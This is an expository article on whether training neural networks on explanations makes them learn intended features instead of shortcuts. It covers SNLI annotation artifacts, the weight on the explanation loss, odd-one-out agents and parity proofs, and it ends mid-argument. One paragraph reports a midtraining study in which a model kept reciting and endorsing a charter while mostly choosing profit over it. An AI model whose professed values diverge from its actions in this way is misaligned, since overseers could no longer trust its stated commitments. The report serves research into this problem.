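# Feature learning from explanations: whether training on explanation tokens makes networks learn the intended features, and what the weight on the explanation loss does

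## Why labels leave the choice of feature open, and how explanations enter training

Learning from explanations is a family of machine-learning methods that train a neural network on the reasons for answers as well as the answers. In ordinary supervised training, developers show the network inputs paired with correct labels and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the outputs match the labels. An explanation adds another target, which can be a sentence giving the reason for the label, a mark on the part of the input that matters, or the steps that lead to the answer. Some developers use explanations to improve accuracy or to get a model that can justify its output to a user. Others hope that training a network to produce the reason will also make it use that reason to choose its answer. Labels alone cannot ensure this, because very different rules can fit the same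 labels.

### One word that predicts the label

In natural language inference, a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 570,000 such pairs. The premises come from photo captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label. Their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." Suppose a worker who needs a contradiction writes "The dogs are sleeping."

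A dog cannot run and sleep at once, so anyone who understands both sentences will agree with the label. A much cruder rule gives the same answer: label any hypothesis that mentions sleeping a contradiction. Most captions describe somebody doing something, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that sleep contradicts any activity. Workers in a hurry often wrote contradictions this way. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping" in hypotheses, 88% of them labeled contradiction.

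The problem extends beyond one word. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the SNLI hypotheses without the premises, and it got 67% of the test labels right. Always guessing the most common label gets 34%. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not obviously help, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar giveaways in model-written hypotheses. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "nobody", "no" and "never" among the strongest cues for contradiction in SNLI.

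One network might answer "contradiction" whenever "sleeping" appears, while another uses the meaning of the sentences. On every training pair that contains the word and is labelled contradiction, both give the same output and receive the same penalty. The remaining 12% of pairs distinguish them only weakly, because a large network can rely on the word and memorise the exceptions. Without exceptions, nothing in the labels would favour the network that uses meaning. A pair like "A baby naps in a stroller" and "The baby is sleeping" exposes the difference, because it contains the word but no contradiction.

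The intended feature here is the conflict in meaning, because the designers want the network to base its answer on it. The word "sleeping" is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but not where that correlation breaks. Features that agree throughout training are called confounded.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a formal definition that splits the input into a core and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the label beyond what the core provides during training, but not during deployment. This definition suits cases where the intended feature is noisy or incomplete, but it does not cover full confounding. If meaning already determines every label, the word "sleeping" adds no information even in training, yet a network may still rely on it. A definition based on the network's behavior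 handles this case better. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) compares two features by the model's performance on conflicting samples, where the features point to different labels.

When features are confounded, networks tend to learn the simpler one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a small network favours a simple cue when the cue's correlation with the label is at its strongest.

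### What a network represents and what its output uses

A network transforms its input through a series of hidden layers, and an output layer turns the result into an answer. Feature learning covers both what the hidden layers come to represent and which of those representations the output layer uses.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They took an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs and trained it on a version where every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. On test images that mixed birds and backgrounds, its accuracy was 38.4% on the combination it classified worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. It had learned to recognise the birds,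 but the background often outweighed the bird in its predictions.

In other experiments they trained networks, without pretraining, on images made of two stacked halves, one easy and one hard. Some of these networks scored 0% on the worst combination of halves, yet a simple classifier fitted to their hidden layers could still recover the hard half. This recovery worked poorly when the easy half predicted the label perfectly and the hard half was a photograph of a car or truck.

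The damage can also extend beyond the output layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some blocks of layers on data with a planted shortcut and the other blocks on clean data, then measured how much each block reduced accuracy. No single block accounted for the whole drop. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and deep layers by losing the intended feature. So an explanation might need both to preserve the intended feature in the hidden layers and to make the output depend on it.

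### Kinds of explanation and orders of output

For the two dogs, a highlight would mark the words "running" and "sleeping". A free-text explanation would be a sentence such as "A dog cannot run and sleep at the same time." A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, would go step by step: the dogs are running, running animals are awake, the dogs in the hypothesis are asleep, so the sentences conflict. The last two types overlap, because a free-text explanation written before the answer is in effect a short trace.

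*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected highlights and free-text explanations for the whole of SNLI. Workers marked the words they thought essential, then wrote a reason using them. For a premise in which an adult holds a stick and a hypothesis in which an adult walks away empty-handed, a worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

Such sentences tie the label to the premise, which is the main argument for training on them. Camburu and colleagues tested this by hiding the premise. From the hypothesis alone, one network got 66 of 100 test labels right, while another wrote correct explanations for only 6.83 of the same 100 pairs, counting partial marks. Part of this tenfold gap arose because explanations were hard for these networks even with the premise. A comparable model that saw both sentences got 80 labels right and wrote about 28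 correct explanations. Hiding the premise therefore reduced correct labels by under a fifth and correct explanations by about three quarters. But explanations have giveaways too. Workers often filled in templates of the form "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which a network can copy without understanding either sentence, and the team had to collect 11% of the explanations again.

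A self-rationalising model outputs both a label and a written explanation. In label-first training, the network outputs a label, such as "contradiction", and then explains it. In explanation-first training, it writes the explanation and then the label. Camburu and colleagues built both. Their label-first model was about as accurate as a model without explanations (83.96% against 84.01%), but when its label was correct, its explanation was correct only 34.68% of the time. Their best explanation-first model got 64.27% of its explanations right but lost about two points of accuracy. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the network to produce the label and the explanation as separate outputs. A prefix on the input determines which one the network produces, so users who want only the label never have to generate the explanation.

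### The joint objective

Whatever the order, most of these methods add an explanation term to the usual training loss, which gradient descent reduces through many small changes to the weights:

L = L_label + λ L_explanation

L_label is the average penalty for the labels, −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), where N is the number of training examples, xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its correct label, and p is the probability that the network assigns to that label. The penalty for an example is near zero when this probability is close to 1 and becomes large as it approaches 0.

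L_explanation applies the same penalty to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the written explanation: −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(rᵢₜ | xᵢ, earlier tokens), where rᵢₜ is the t-th token of the i-th explanation. In label-first training, the earlier tokens include the label. For highlights, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) describes a term that compares the region a person marked with an attribution map, which scores how much each part of the input influenced the output.

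The weight on the explanation loss is λ. At λ = 0, training uses labels alone. At a very large λ, the label term has little effect, so the network mainly learns to write explanations, and a separate label output may stay close to untrained. Many papers instead use α L_label + (1 − α) L_explanation, which is equivalent to λ = (1 − α)/α after rescaling. Camburu and colleagues tried α from 0.1 to 0.9, so λ from 9 down to about 0.11, and chose α = 0.6, or λ ≈ 0.67. For their explanation-first model, they set α = 0, which removes the label classifier, and trained a second network to predict the label from the explanation.

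The weight can change during training. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) raises α from 0 to 0.7 early in joint training, so the explanation loss dominates at first and λ ends near 0.43. Summing the loss over an explanation's tokens, instead of averaging it, also gives long explanations extra weight that λ doesn't include.

Camburu and colleagues chose α by accuracy on ordinary validation data, where the best setting scored 84.37% and the model without explanations scored 84.30%. That was reasonable because they wanted explanations without losing accuracy. But this method can't identify which λ stops a network from relying on a shortcut, because the shortcut works on the validation data too.

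### Three routes from the explanation to the answer

The explanation loss could change the predicted label through the layers that the label and explanation outputs share. To write that a dog cannot run and sleep at once, the network needs some representation of the conflict, and the label output can then use that representation.

In a toy example, the last shared layer holds two signals, a·s and b·m, where s is 1 if the word "sleeping" appears and m is 1 if the meanings conflict. The label output is u(a·s) + v(b·m), where u and v are its own weights. If s and m agree on every training pair, all choices of u and v with the same total ua + vb have the same label loss. If u and v start at zero and the shared layer is held fixed, gradient descent moves them in the ratio a to b, so the two features contribute to the answer in the ratio a² to b². A word signal twice as strong as the meaning signal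 therefore supplies four fifths of the answer. Explanation training can shift this balance by raising b, but L_explanation does not depend on u or v, so a larger λ does not affect them directly.

The shared-layer route therefore fails mainly when the network represents the intended feature to write the explanation but still uses the shortcut to predict the label. The Waterbirds result shows that this state is possible, but those networks were trained on labels alone, so the result does not show how often explanation training produces it. Hasan and colleagues describe a related problem, task separation, in which a model treats prediction and explanation as independent tasks, and they point out that the method of Hsieh and colleagues does nothing to make the two agree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) go further in *SCOTT*, arguing that an explanation written after the label, or as a side task,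 does not affect the decision by design. That is true when the model is answering, but the explanation loss may still have affected the decision by changing the shared weights during training.

When the network writes the explanation first, the explanation can affect the answer more directly, because the network can compute its answer from the text it has just produced. But Wang and colleagues warn that if some cue in the question predicts the answer, the network may ignore the explanation and go straight from question to answer. They therefore had a larger model write explanations for wrong answers, and trained the smaller model to give that wrong answer whenever it received such an explanation, so that the question alone no longer determined the output. The smaller model's explanations became more useful for predicting its answers, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

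A stricter design gives the label classifier the explanation but not the question, as in the explanation-first model of Camburu and colleagues. They thought this made it safer to trust that a correct label comes from the right reasons. The design guarantees that the label comes from the explanation, but the explanation may still come from the shortcut, because a network that detects "sleeping" can generate "one cannot do that while asleep" for almost any caption.

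Explanations can also teach a concept that the network uses to interpret later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. The first copy's documents appealed to affordability and the second's to American culture. Both copies then trained on identical cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper things in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions. This set-up has no λ, and the nearest equivalent is the quantity of documents relative to examples.

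The concept may stop guiding the model's decisions as soon as the examples are no longer neutral. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships, then on 8,192 decisions that fitted both the charter and profit-seeking. Where the two motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training decisions (2%) favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as much as before. Profit-seeking now fitted every example, while the charter fitted only 98% of them.

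### What counts as evidence of changed reliance

Ordinary test accuracy cannot show which feature a network uses, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same shortcuts. Accuracy may stay the same when a network switches from a shortcut to the intended feature. It may even fall, because the network loses correct predictions that the shortcut produced.

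A shifted test breaks the correlation between a shortcut and the label. Dembinsky and colleagues planted shortcuts such as a coloured square that matched the class of a training image up to 95% of the time, then assigned them at random in the test images. For language, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) used two tests in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* One was HANS, which experts wrote to catch models that rely on surface patterns of syntax. The other was a set of sentence pairs that people had edited to change the correct label.

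A hard subset keeps only the original test items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Gururangan and colleagues used the SNLI items that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. A leading model of the time scored 72.7% on these items, 93.4% on the rest, and 86.5% on the full test set. Ross and colleagues built their subsets by counting a word as a cue if its statistical association with a label scored above 2; "sleeping" scored 80.68. The subsets can be small (the inference task in Ross and colleagues' study had 333 hard items and 76 easy ones), and hard items may be difficult for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A low score therefore means little by itself. It is more useful to compare the model with one of the same kind trained without explanations, on both the hard score and the gap between easy and hard items.

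The most direct test uses inputs that show only one feature. Dembinsky and colleagues gave their networks images with only the object or only the shortcut, and subtracted accuracy on the shortcut images from accuracy on the object images. A positive difference means that the object drives performance. But such inputs look unlike anything in training. Kirichenko and colleagues noted that blacking out a handwritten digit does not remove its influence, because an empty patch looks more like a 1 than a 0. They also fitted classifiers to the hidden layers, but an accurate classifier shows only that the network represents a feature.

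Attribution scores can point to a shortcut. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes an SNLI model for which "sleeping" received extremely high importance, while other words necessary for the contradiction received little. But attribution scores are much weaker evidence that a shortcut has gone, particularly after training that rewarded good-looking scores. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it agrees with a person's, without being faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the model's output. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks directly on where attribution should fall, the share of attribution on the object rose by as much as 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy on the shifted test rose by at most 1.6. Some of the most faithful explanations in their experiments came from networks without this training, and those networks'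 attribution maps highlighted the coloured square.

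## Agents that name the odd object out: explanations separating colour, shape and texture

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on confounded features. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their experiment is the clearest early case of explanations changing which feature a network uses.

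### The task and the agent

The agent is in a room with four objects and has to pick the odd one out. One object might be green while the rest are purple. The objects' other attributes come in pairs, such as two pentagons and two triangles. The agent therefore has to compare all four objects, because if it had seen only two pentagons and one triangle, it might think the triangle was the odd one out.

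Lampinen and colleagues built the task in two versions. In the flat version, the agent sees the whole room as a small image and chooses an object by walking onto it. Objects vary in colour (19 options), shape (11), texture (6) and type of position (4). In the 3D version, the agent has a first-person view and must remember objects it is no longer facing. The agent earns a reward of 1 for the right choice and nothing for a wrong one.

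A visual encoder turns each image into a vector. A memory, here a four-layer transformer, combines that vector with what the agent saw earlier. Several small output networks, called heads, take the memory's output as input. The policy head picks the next action, a value head estimates future reward, and an explanation head produces a sentence. The policy head doesn't receive that sentence, and the agent is given no explanations at test time. Explanations can therefore affect the agent's answers only through training, by changing the encoder and memory that the heads share.

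A program writes the target sentences from the true state of the room. Property explanations come when the agent is next to an object, for example "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner." Reward explanations come after the agent chooses, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped." After a wrong choice, the sentence lists the features that the chosen object shares with others. Property explanations are descriptions, but Lampinen and colleagues count them as explanations because they mention only properties that matter to the task.

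Agents trained with both kinds of explanation solved 91.3% of episodes in the flat version, against 61.9% for agents trained on rewards alone. In the 3D version the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, and choosing at random would give 25%. In the flat version, the agents without explanations learned to spot an odd position and, partly, an odd colour, but they hardly learned shape and texture. Similar agents made some progress on shape and texture when only those features mattered, which suggests that the easier features had interfered with learning them.

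### Confounded in training, separated in the test

These scores show higher accuracy, but not whether explanations change which feature an agent learns when several work equally well. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues altered the flat version so that the target differed in colour, shape and texture from the other three objects, which matched one another. Looking for the odd colour, the odd shape or the odd texture always led to the same object, so the rewards did not favour any of these rules. In the test, one object had the odd colour, another the odd shape and a third the odd texture, while the fourth was ordinary in every respect, so the agent's choice showed which rule it was using.

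One group of agents trained without explanations. The other groups got property and reward explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. Each condition had three training runs with different random seeds.

| Feature | Choices following it, no explanations | Choices following it, explanations naming only this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% ± 2.6 | 95.5% ± 0.9 |
| Shape | 24.2% ± 7.6 | 87.5% ± 2.9 |
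| Texture | 15.4% ± 6.7 | 86.2% ± 0.9 |

With only three runs, the exact rates could shift if more were added. But the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, because texture gains 71 percentage points and the standard deviations are below 8.

The comparison between the explained groups is even more useful, because they differed only in the dimension that the sentences named. They had the same kind of rooms, the same rewards and the same kinds of sentences, so extra supervision in general cannot explain why agents went to the odd shape in one group and the odd texture in another. The cheese-preference experiment on language models similarly pairs identical examples with different reasons.

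The preference for colour is expected in these networks. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) treats colour as the easiest feature, because a single pixel of an object reveals it, and reports that plain convolutional networks represent it more strongly than shape. Residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, represented shape more strongly even though they too learned colour first. The flat version used a plain convolutional encoder, so the 55% may not hold for other designs.

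It is less clear why the policy followed the explained feature, since nothing forced it to. As in the earlier toy example, predicting shape words may strengthen the shape signal in the shared layers until it outweighs colour in the policy. Another possibility is that reward explanations teach the network the computation the policy needs, because it has to work out which shape is the odd one to produce "uniquely" together with a shape word. Lampinen and colleagues always gave both kinds of explanation in this experiment, so it cannot separate the two possibilities.

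In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, an overlapping team (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained agents only to imitate a hand-written expert in the same confounded rooms, so the agents never acted during training. The expert's choices fit all three rules, just as the rewards had. Agents that also predicted shape explanations again tended to pick the odd shape in the test, and the same held for colour and texture, so the effect does not depend on trial and error.

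### Why the feature values must recombine

The whole result depends on a condition that Lampinen and colleagues give in a footnote. The odd object is always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, but the values of these features recombine across episodes, so it may be a red triangle in one episode and a blue triangle in another. The invented episodes below show what would happen if the values did not recombine. They compare the correct shape word with the output of a network that uses only colour and has learned "red means triangle, blue means square, green means circle".

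| Set-up | Target | Other three objects | Correct shape word | Word from the colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values recombine | red striped triangle | blue plain squares | triangle | triangle |
| Values recombine | red dotted square | green plain circles | square | triangle (wrong) |
| Values recombine | blue plain triangle | red striped circles | triangle | square (wrong) |
| Values locked | red striped triangle | blue plain squares | triangle | triangle |
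| Values locked | blue plain square | green dotted circles | square | square |
| Values locked | green dotted circle | red striped triangles | circle | circle |

When the features' values are locked together, every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle. A network that ignores shape can then predict every explanation perfectly, so the explanation loss has the same minimum whichever feature the network uses. Raising λ, the weight on that loss, therefore doesn't favour either feature.

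When feature values recombine, colour no longer reveals the shape word. Suppose the 11 shapes are equally common and independent of colour. A network that uses only colour then has an average loss of at least ln 11, or about 2.4, on the shape word, while a network that uses shape can get close to zero. The weight on the explanation loss, λ, multiplies this difference.

Explanations can separate two features only if the content of the explanations varies independently of the shortcut. The stock explanation "one cannot do that while asleep" does not meet this condition.

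Lampinen and colleagues did not train agents on locked values, so the nearest measurements come from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024). It studies image networks that first predict named concepts, such as "red fruit" and "circular fruit", and then compute the label from those concepts alone. If a dataset contains cherries but no strawberries, the two concepts always occur together and a network cannot distinguish them.

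They also prove a version for imperfect correlations. Suppose the network already identifies some concepts perfectly, and s of their values each predict a further concept with probability at least 1 − α. If each of those values occurs with probability at least β, some predictor can infer the further concept from the known ones with an error of at most α + (1 − β)^s. Strong correlations therefore let a network score well on a concept without learning to detect it in the image.

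Raman and colleagues varied the share of concept combinations in the training data from 25% to 100% and measured how far the predicted probability of a concept could move between images that agreed on that concept but differed in others. The movement shrank as the share of combinations grew, and at 50% it was down to 0.06 for synthetic shapes and 0.14 for photographs of birds and everyday scenes.

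Recombination gives only partial protection. Even on synthetic images whose shapes varied independently, Raman and colleagues could shift concept predictions by at least 0.4 on average by changing irrelevant parts of the image in ways designed to mislead the network. This is a harsh test, because the altered images look like nothing in the training data. The bird photographs show a more ordinary problem. A network still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was blacked out, because it could infer the colour from the head and body. Features in natural data are often partly correlated like this, and collecting explanations does not make them vary independently, whereas a program that generates a gridworld can.

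### What the controls rule out

Lampinen and colleagues ran most of their controls on the basic task, and some on a harder one that requires the agent to experiment. In the harder task, each episode has four trials, and a single hidden dimension decides all the rewards. During the first three trials the agent has a magic wand that can change the colour, shape or texture of one object. For example, it can make an object unique in shape, pick it, and see whether it gets a reward. In the fourth trial the agent has no wand, a different object is the odd one out in each dimension, and the reward is ten times as large.

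Agents trained with explanations that named the hidden dimension got the last trial right 96.9% of the time when the experiments were easy and 90.5% when they were hard. Agents trained without explanations stayed near 24% in both. Each condition had four seeds. The agents trained with explanations follow whichever feature their own experiments have picked out, which goes further than learning a fixed preference for one feature.

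The evidence suggests that explanations did more than give the agents extra information. Every agent in the flat version, with or without explanations, also had to reconstruct its input image, which supplies far more detail than a sentence. Reconstruction did not make up for the lack of explanations, and removing it did not hurt the agents that had them. Teaching object properties through extra tasks, such as "choose the red object", did not help much either. The experiments with extra tasks and without reconstruction had only two seeds per condition.

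Agents that received explanations as input did no better than agents that had none. Agents that both received and predicted explanations learned worse than those that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy the explanation they were given without working anything out from the image.

The explanations also had to fit the situation. Random explanations from any possible room did not help, so the benefit does not come merely from predicting structured text. Explanations that were possible in the current room but unrelated to the agent's actions still worked on the basic task, though much more slowly, and failed completely on the task with the wand.

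In the 2D version, the agent could learn from either kind of explanation alone, though it learned faster with both. In 3D, property explanations accounted for most of the benefit, perhaps because they help the agent remember an object before turning away. Reward explanations were necessary in the wand experiments, where property explanations alone produced no learning on the hard levels. Each condition with only one kind of explanation had two seeds.

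These controls all measure whether agents learn to solve a task. None repeats the confounded training, so we don't know whether, for example, property explanations alone would make an agent rely on texture instead of colour.

### A weight chosen by magnitude

The explanation weight λ was 0.033 in the main experiments and 0.2 in the task with the wand. Lampinen and colleagues picked these values so that the explanation loss was about as large as the reinforcement-learning losses early in training. They report no sweep over λ, so the experiment shows that a suitable weight exists but not how small λ could be before agents go back to choosing by colour, or whether a larger value would have closed the remaining gap of 12 to 14 points for shape and texture.

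In the imitation study, Lampinen and colleagues used a weight of 0.1 on the explanation loss for the task with the wand, and mention that a smaller value slightly impaired learning. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) is the only related study with a sweep over the weight, λ. Its agents predict a description of their own state, including their position, their current goal, what they are carrying and whether the last action helped. Across 60 gridworld tasks with ten seeds each, these agents did better than agents without the descriptions on all the medium-difficulty tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Changing λ made little difference to the speed of learning but did affect the final reward. Nasir and colleagues did not test competing features against each other, so their sweep covers only performance.

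Nasir and colleagues' default of λ = 1 gives each token about a third of the weight it gets from Lampinen and colleagues' λ of 0.033. Nasir and colleagues average the loss over the 90 tokens of a description, so each token gets a weight of about 0.011. Lampinen and colleagues sum over tokens, so each gets the full 0.033. Most of the 90 tokens are fixed template words that a network soon predicts perfectly, and only 24 carry any information. Comparing λ across papers makes little sense without these details and the scale of the other losses.

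### Beyond perfect sentences and small agents

In the 2022 experiments, every explanation was correct, came from a template and named exactly the intended dimension. The agents were small and learned their few words from scratch, over many repetitions. People who annotate real data make mistakes, mention several features at once and disagree about what matters. Lampinen and colleagues did not test how much of this noise explanations can contain before they stop helping.

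Human text is not always worse, however. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) trained agents to uncover hidden patterns on a grid of 16 tiles. Some patterns came from people asked to follow a simple rule, and others from a network that imitated the statistics of the human patterns. People do better on the human patterns, but agents trained on them without text did better on the network's patterns, so the agents had evidently learned something other than what people rely on.

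Kumar and colleagues then had agents predict numerical summaries of written descriptions, with 15 agents per condition. People's descriptions, which mentioned lines, shapes and letters, reversed the agents' results and made them resemble the human ones. Template sentences that listed the coordinates of each red tile were perfectly accurate, yet agents trained on them still did better on the network's patterns. The effect apparently depended on whether the text contained the right abstraction. Kumar and colleagues note that a template with that abstraction built in might work just as well, and the odd-one-out sentences are templates of this kind.

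The small agents gained only from predicting explanations, not from receiving them as input, but scale may change this. In the 2023 study, Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, a text version of the wand task, with four worked examples in the prompt. Only two of the three dimensions ever mattered in the examples. The model could handle the third when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, but failed without them. A model that already understands language can therefore use an explanation it only reads.

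For robots, learning to predict reasoning as a separate task alongside actions is one of the weaker options. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, using written reasoning about object locations and next steps. In one version, half of each training batch taught the model to produce reasoning and the other half taught it to produce actions, much like the odd-one-out agents. This improved success in simulation, but by less than training on reasoning first and actions afterwards, which added 5.4 percentage points. The best of the faster versions, which write no reasoning at test time, succeeded about 90% of the time. Its training examples included the reasoning before the action in some cases and omitted it in others, so the model could use the reasoning while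 learning to act. On real robots, training on reasoning first worked better than this mixed approach.

Chen and colleagues conclude that producing the reasoning improves the model's representations, and that attending to it helps the model use those representations to act. The odd-one-out agents gained both benefits through shared layers alone, on a task where the explanation named the feature the policy needed.

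## Parity: when labels give almost no signal and intermediate steps do

The odd-one-out experiments show that explanations can change which feature an agent uses, but the agents are too complicated for anyone to calculate why. Parity is simple enough that researchers have proved theorems about how networks learn it, both from data that contain a shortcut and from intermediate steps.

### Why the label looks random

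In a parity task, the input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of these bits, so it is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. The network has to learn from examples which k bits matter.

Flipping any one of the k relevant bits flips the label, so knowing only k − 1 of them doesn't help predict the label. For example, if y = x₁·x₂, the label is +1 half the time whether x₁ is +1 or −1. When k is at least 2, every bit, relevant or not, has zero correlation with the label, where correlation is the average of their product over all inputs.

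Parity is hard for gradient descent, which begins by strengthening whatever correlates with the label. Networks can respond to products of several bits as well as to single bits, but a product missing just one of the right bits still has zero correlation with the label. With 64 bits of which 32 matter, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets of 32, and correlation with the label doesn't show which ones are nearly right.

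Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, start from an earlier bound on how much the gradient varies when the relevant subset is chosen at random. The variance is at most F² divided by the number of possible subsets, where F is an upper bound on the size of the model's own gradients. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever subset is right, and tiny numerical errors can hide the difference.

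Kim and Suzuki extend the argument to finite training sets. If k grows in proportion to d and the training set is exponentially large, a method limited to a polynomial number of gradient queries can barely do better than always outputting zero. For training sets of polynomial size, their result is weaker and rules out learning only within a certain polynomial number of steps.

The proof assumes worst-case errors in the gradient, which are harsher than the rounding errors of ordinary training. It also covers only methods that use the examples through an averaged gradient. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can find the subset from a number of labelled examples proportional to d, so the labels do contain the answer. Sample-size bounds that ignore the optimiser therefore don't explain why parity is hard.

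### A shortcut in three bits

Suppose the label is y = x₁·x₂, and a third bit s agrees with y in 95% of examples, whatever the values of x₁ and x₂. The intended feature is the product x₁·x₂, and s is the shortcut. x₁ and x₂ each have zero correlation with the label, while s has a correlation of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

If we add an explanation that states the values of x₁ and x₂, the network gets two extra outputs, one with x₁ as its target and one with x₂. Each target has correlation 1 with its own bit and 0 with the other two bits, including s.

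Suppose a hidden unit adds up the three bits with small weights and passes the sum to all three outputs with a weight of 1. If the loss is half the squared error and the outputs are still close to zero, the first gradient step changes each bit's weight in proportion to that bit's correlation with y plus λ times the sum of its correlations with the explanation targets.

| Input bit | Push on its weight at λ = 0 | at λ = 0.1 | at λ = 1 |
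|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| s | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without explanations, the first gradient step strengthens only the weight on s. Adding explanations gives the relevant bits a gradient signal from the first step, and for λ above 0.9 their weights grow faster than the weight on s.

The label output may still follow s. Suppose the hidden layer carries x₁, x₂ and s separately, and the label output is a weighted sum of them. The first push on the three weights is again 0, 0 and 0.9. Raising λ doesn't change these numbers, as in the toy example with "sleeping". To use x₁ and x₂ for the label, the network needs a hidden unit that responds to their product, but it can output both values perfectly without one.

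Training on the labels can still build such a unit, but s weakens the gradient towards it. Once the label output has fitted s as well as it can, it gives a probability of 0.95 to the label that s indicates. Its error (one minus the probability of the correct label) is then 0.05 on the 95% of examples where s is right and 0.95 on the other 5%. Each group contributes 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 to the gradient towards the product, for a total of 0.095. Fitting s has therefore cut this gradient by 81% from its value of 0.5 at the start of training, when every label had a probability of 0.5.

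For the weight on s, the two contributions have opposite signs and cancel, so the weight stops growing. Only the exceptions, 5% of the examples, count against relying on s. On the rest, the network could reduce its error just as well by relying on s even more.

If s always agrees with y, the error on every example and the gradient towards the product both approach zero as the weight on s grows. The explanation still varies independently of the shortcut, as the odd-one-out task required, because x₁ and x₂ are each +1 half the time for either value of s. The explanation loss therefore forces the network to represent x₁ and x₂, even though the label output can get every label right from s.

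Independent variation is therefore enough for the hidden layers to represent the components of the intended feature, but not enough to make the answer depend on them. The agents' reward explanations required both the components and the comparison that the policy needed. Here the corresponding explanation would have to state the product x₁·x₂, which is already the label.

### How a shortcut delays the intended feature

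*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studies the same conflict with longer parities and without explanations. The label is the parity of c bits. The shortcut is the parity of a smaller, separate set of a bits, and it matches the label with probability q. The paper compares the initial gradient on the relevant bits with the gradient on irrelevant bits. Ignoring constants, the difference is (q − ½)·n^(−(a−2)/2) for the shortcut's bits and ½·n^(−(c−2)/2) for the intended ones, where n is the total number of bits.

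The gap between the initial signals for the shortcut and the intended feature grows exponentially with the difference in their lengths. In one experiment, the shortcut used four bits and the intended feature used ten. With 100 input bits, the formula gives an initial signal for the intended feature roughly a million times weaker than the shortcut's.

They also derived a general formula for the slowdown seen in the three-bit example. Once part of the network has fitted the shortcut optimally, the gradient towards the intended feature is 4q(1 − q) times what it would be without the shortcut. This factor is 0.19 at 95% agreement (q = 0.95), 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%.

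Despite the slowdown, their networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly when given unlimited fresh data, even at 99% agreement. When data was limited, the delay led to worse final performance.

The network also tends to keep the shortcut. In the parity experiments, the hidden neurons split into two groups, one for each feature, and almost all the shortcut neurons kept responding to the shortcut after the other group had learned the intended feature. The shortcut faded during training at about 60% agreement but stayed at high agreement.

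A simplified loss shows why. Let γ_c be the strength with which the intended feature pushes the output towards the correct label, and γ_s the strength of the shortcut. With φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the average loss is

−q log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − q) log φ(γ_c − γ_s)

At 95% agreement, the γ_s that minimises this loss is about 2.9 when γ_c is zero. This value falls as γ_c grows, but never below ½ ln(q/(1 − q)), or about 1.5. Setting the derivative to zero gives this bound, whereas Qiu and colleagues put the limit at zero. The bound is above zero because a bit that is usually right still lowers the loss a little as long as the network's confidence is finite.

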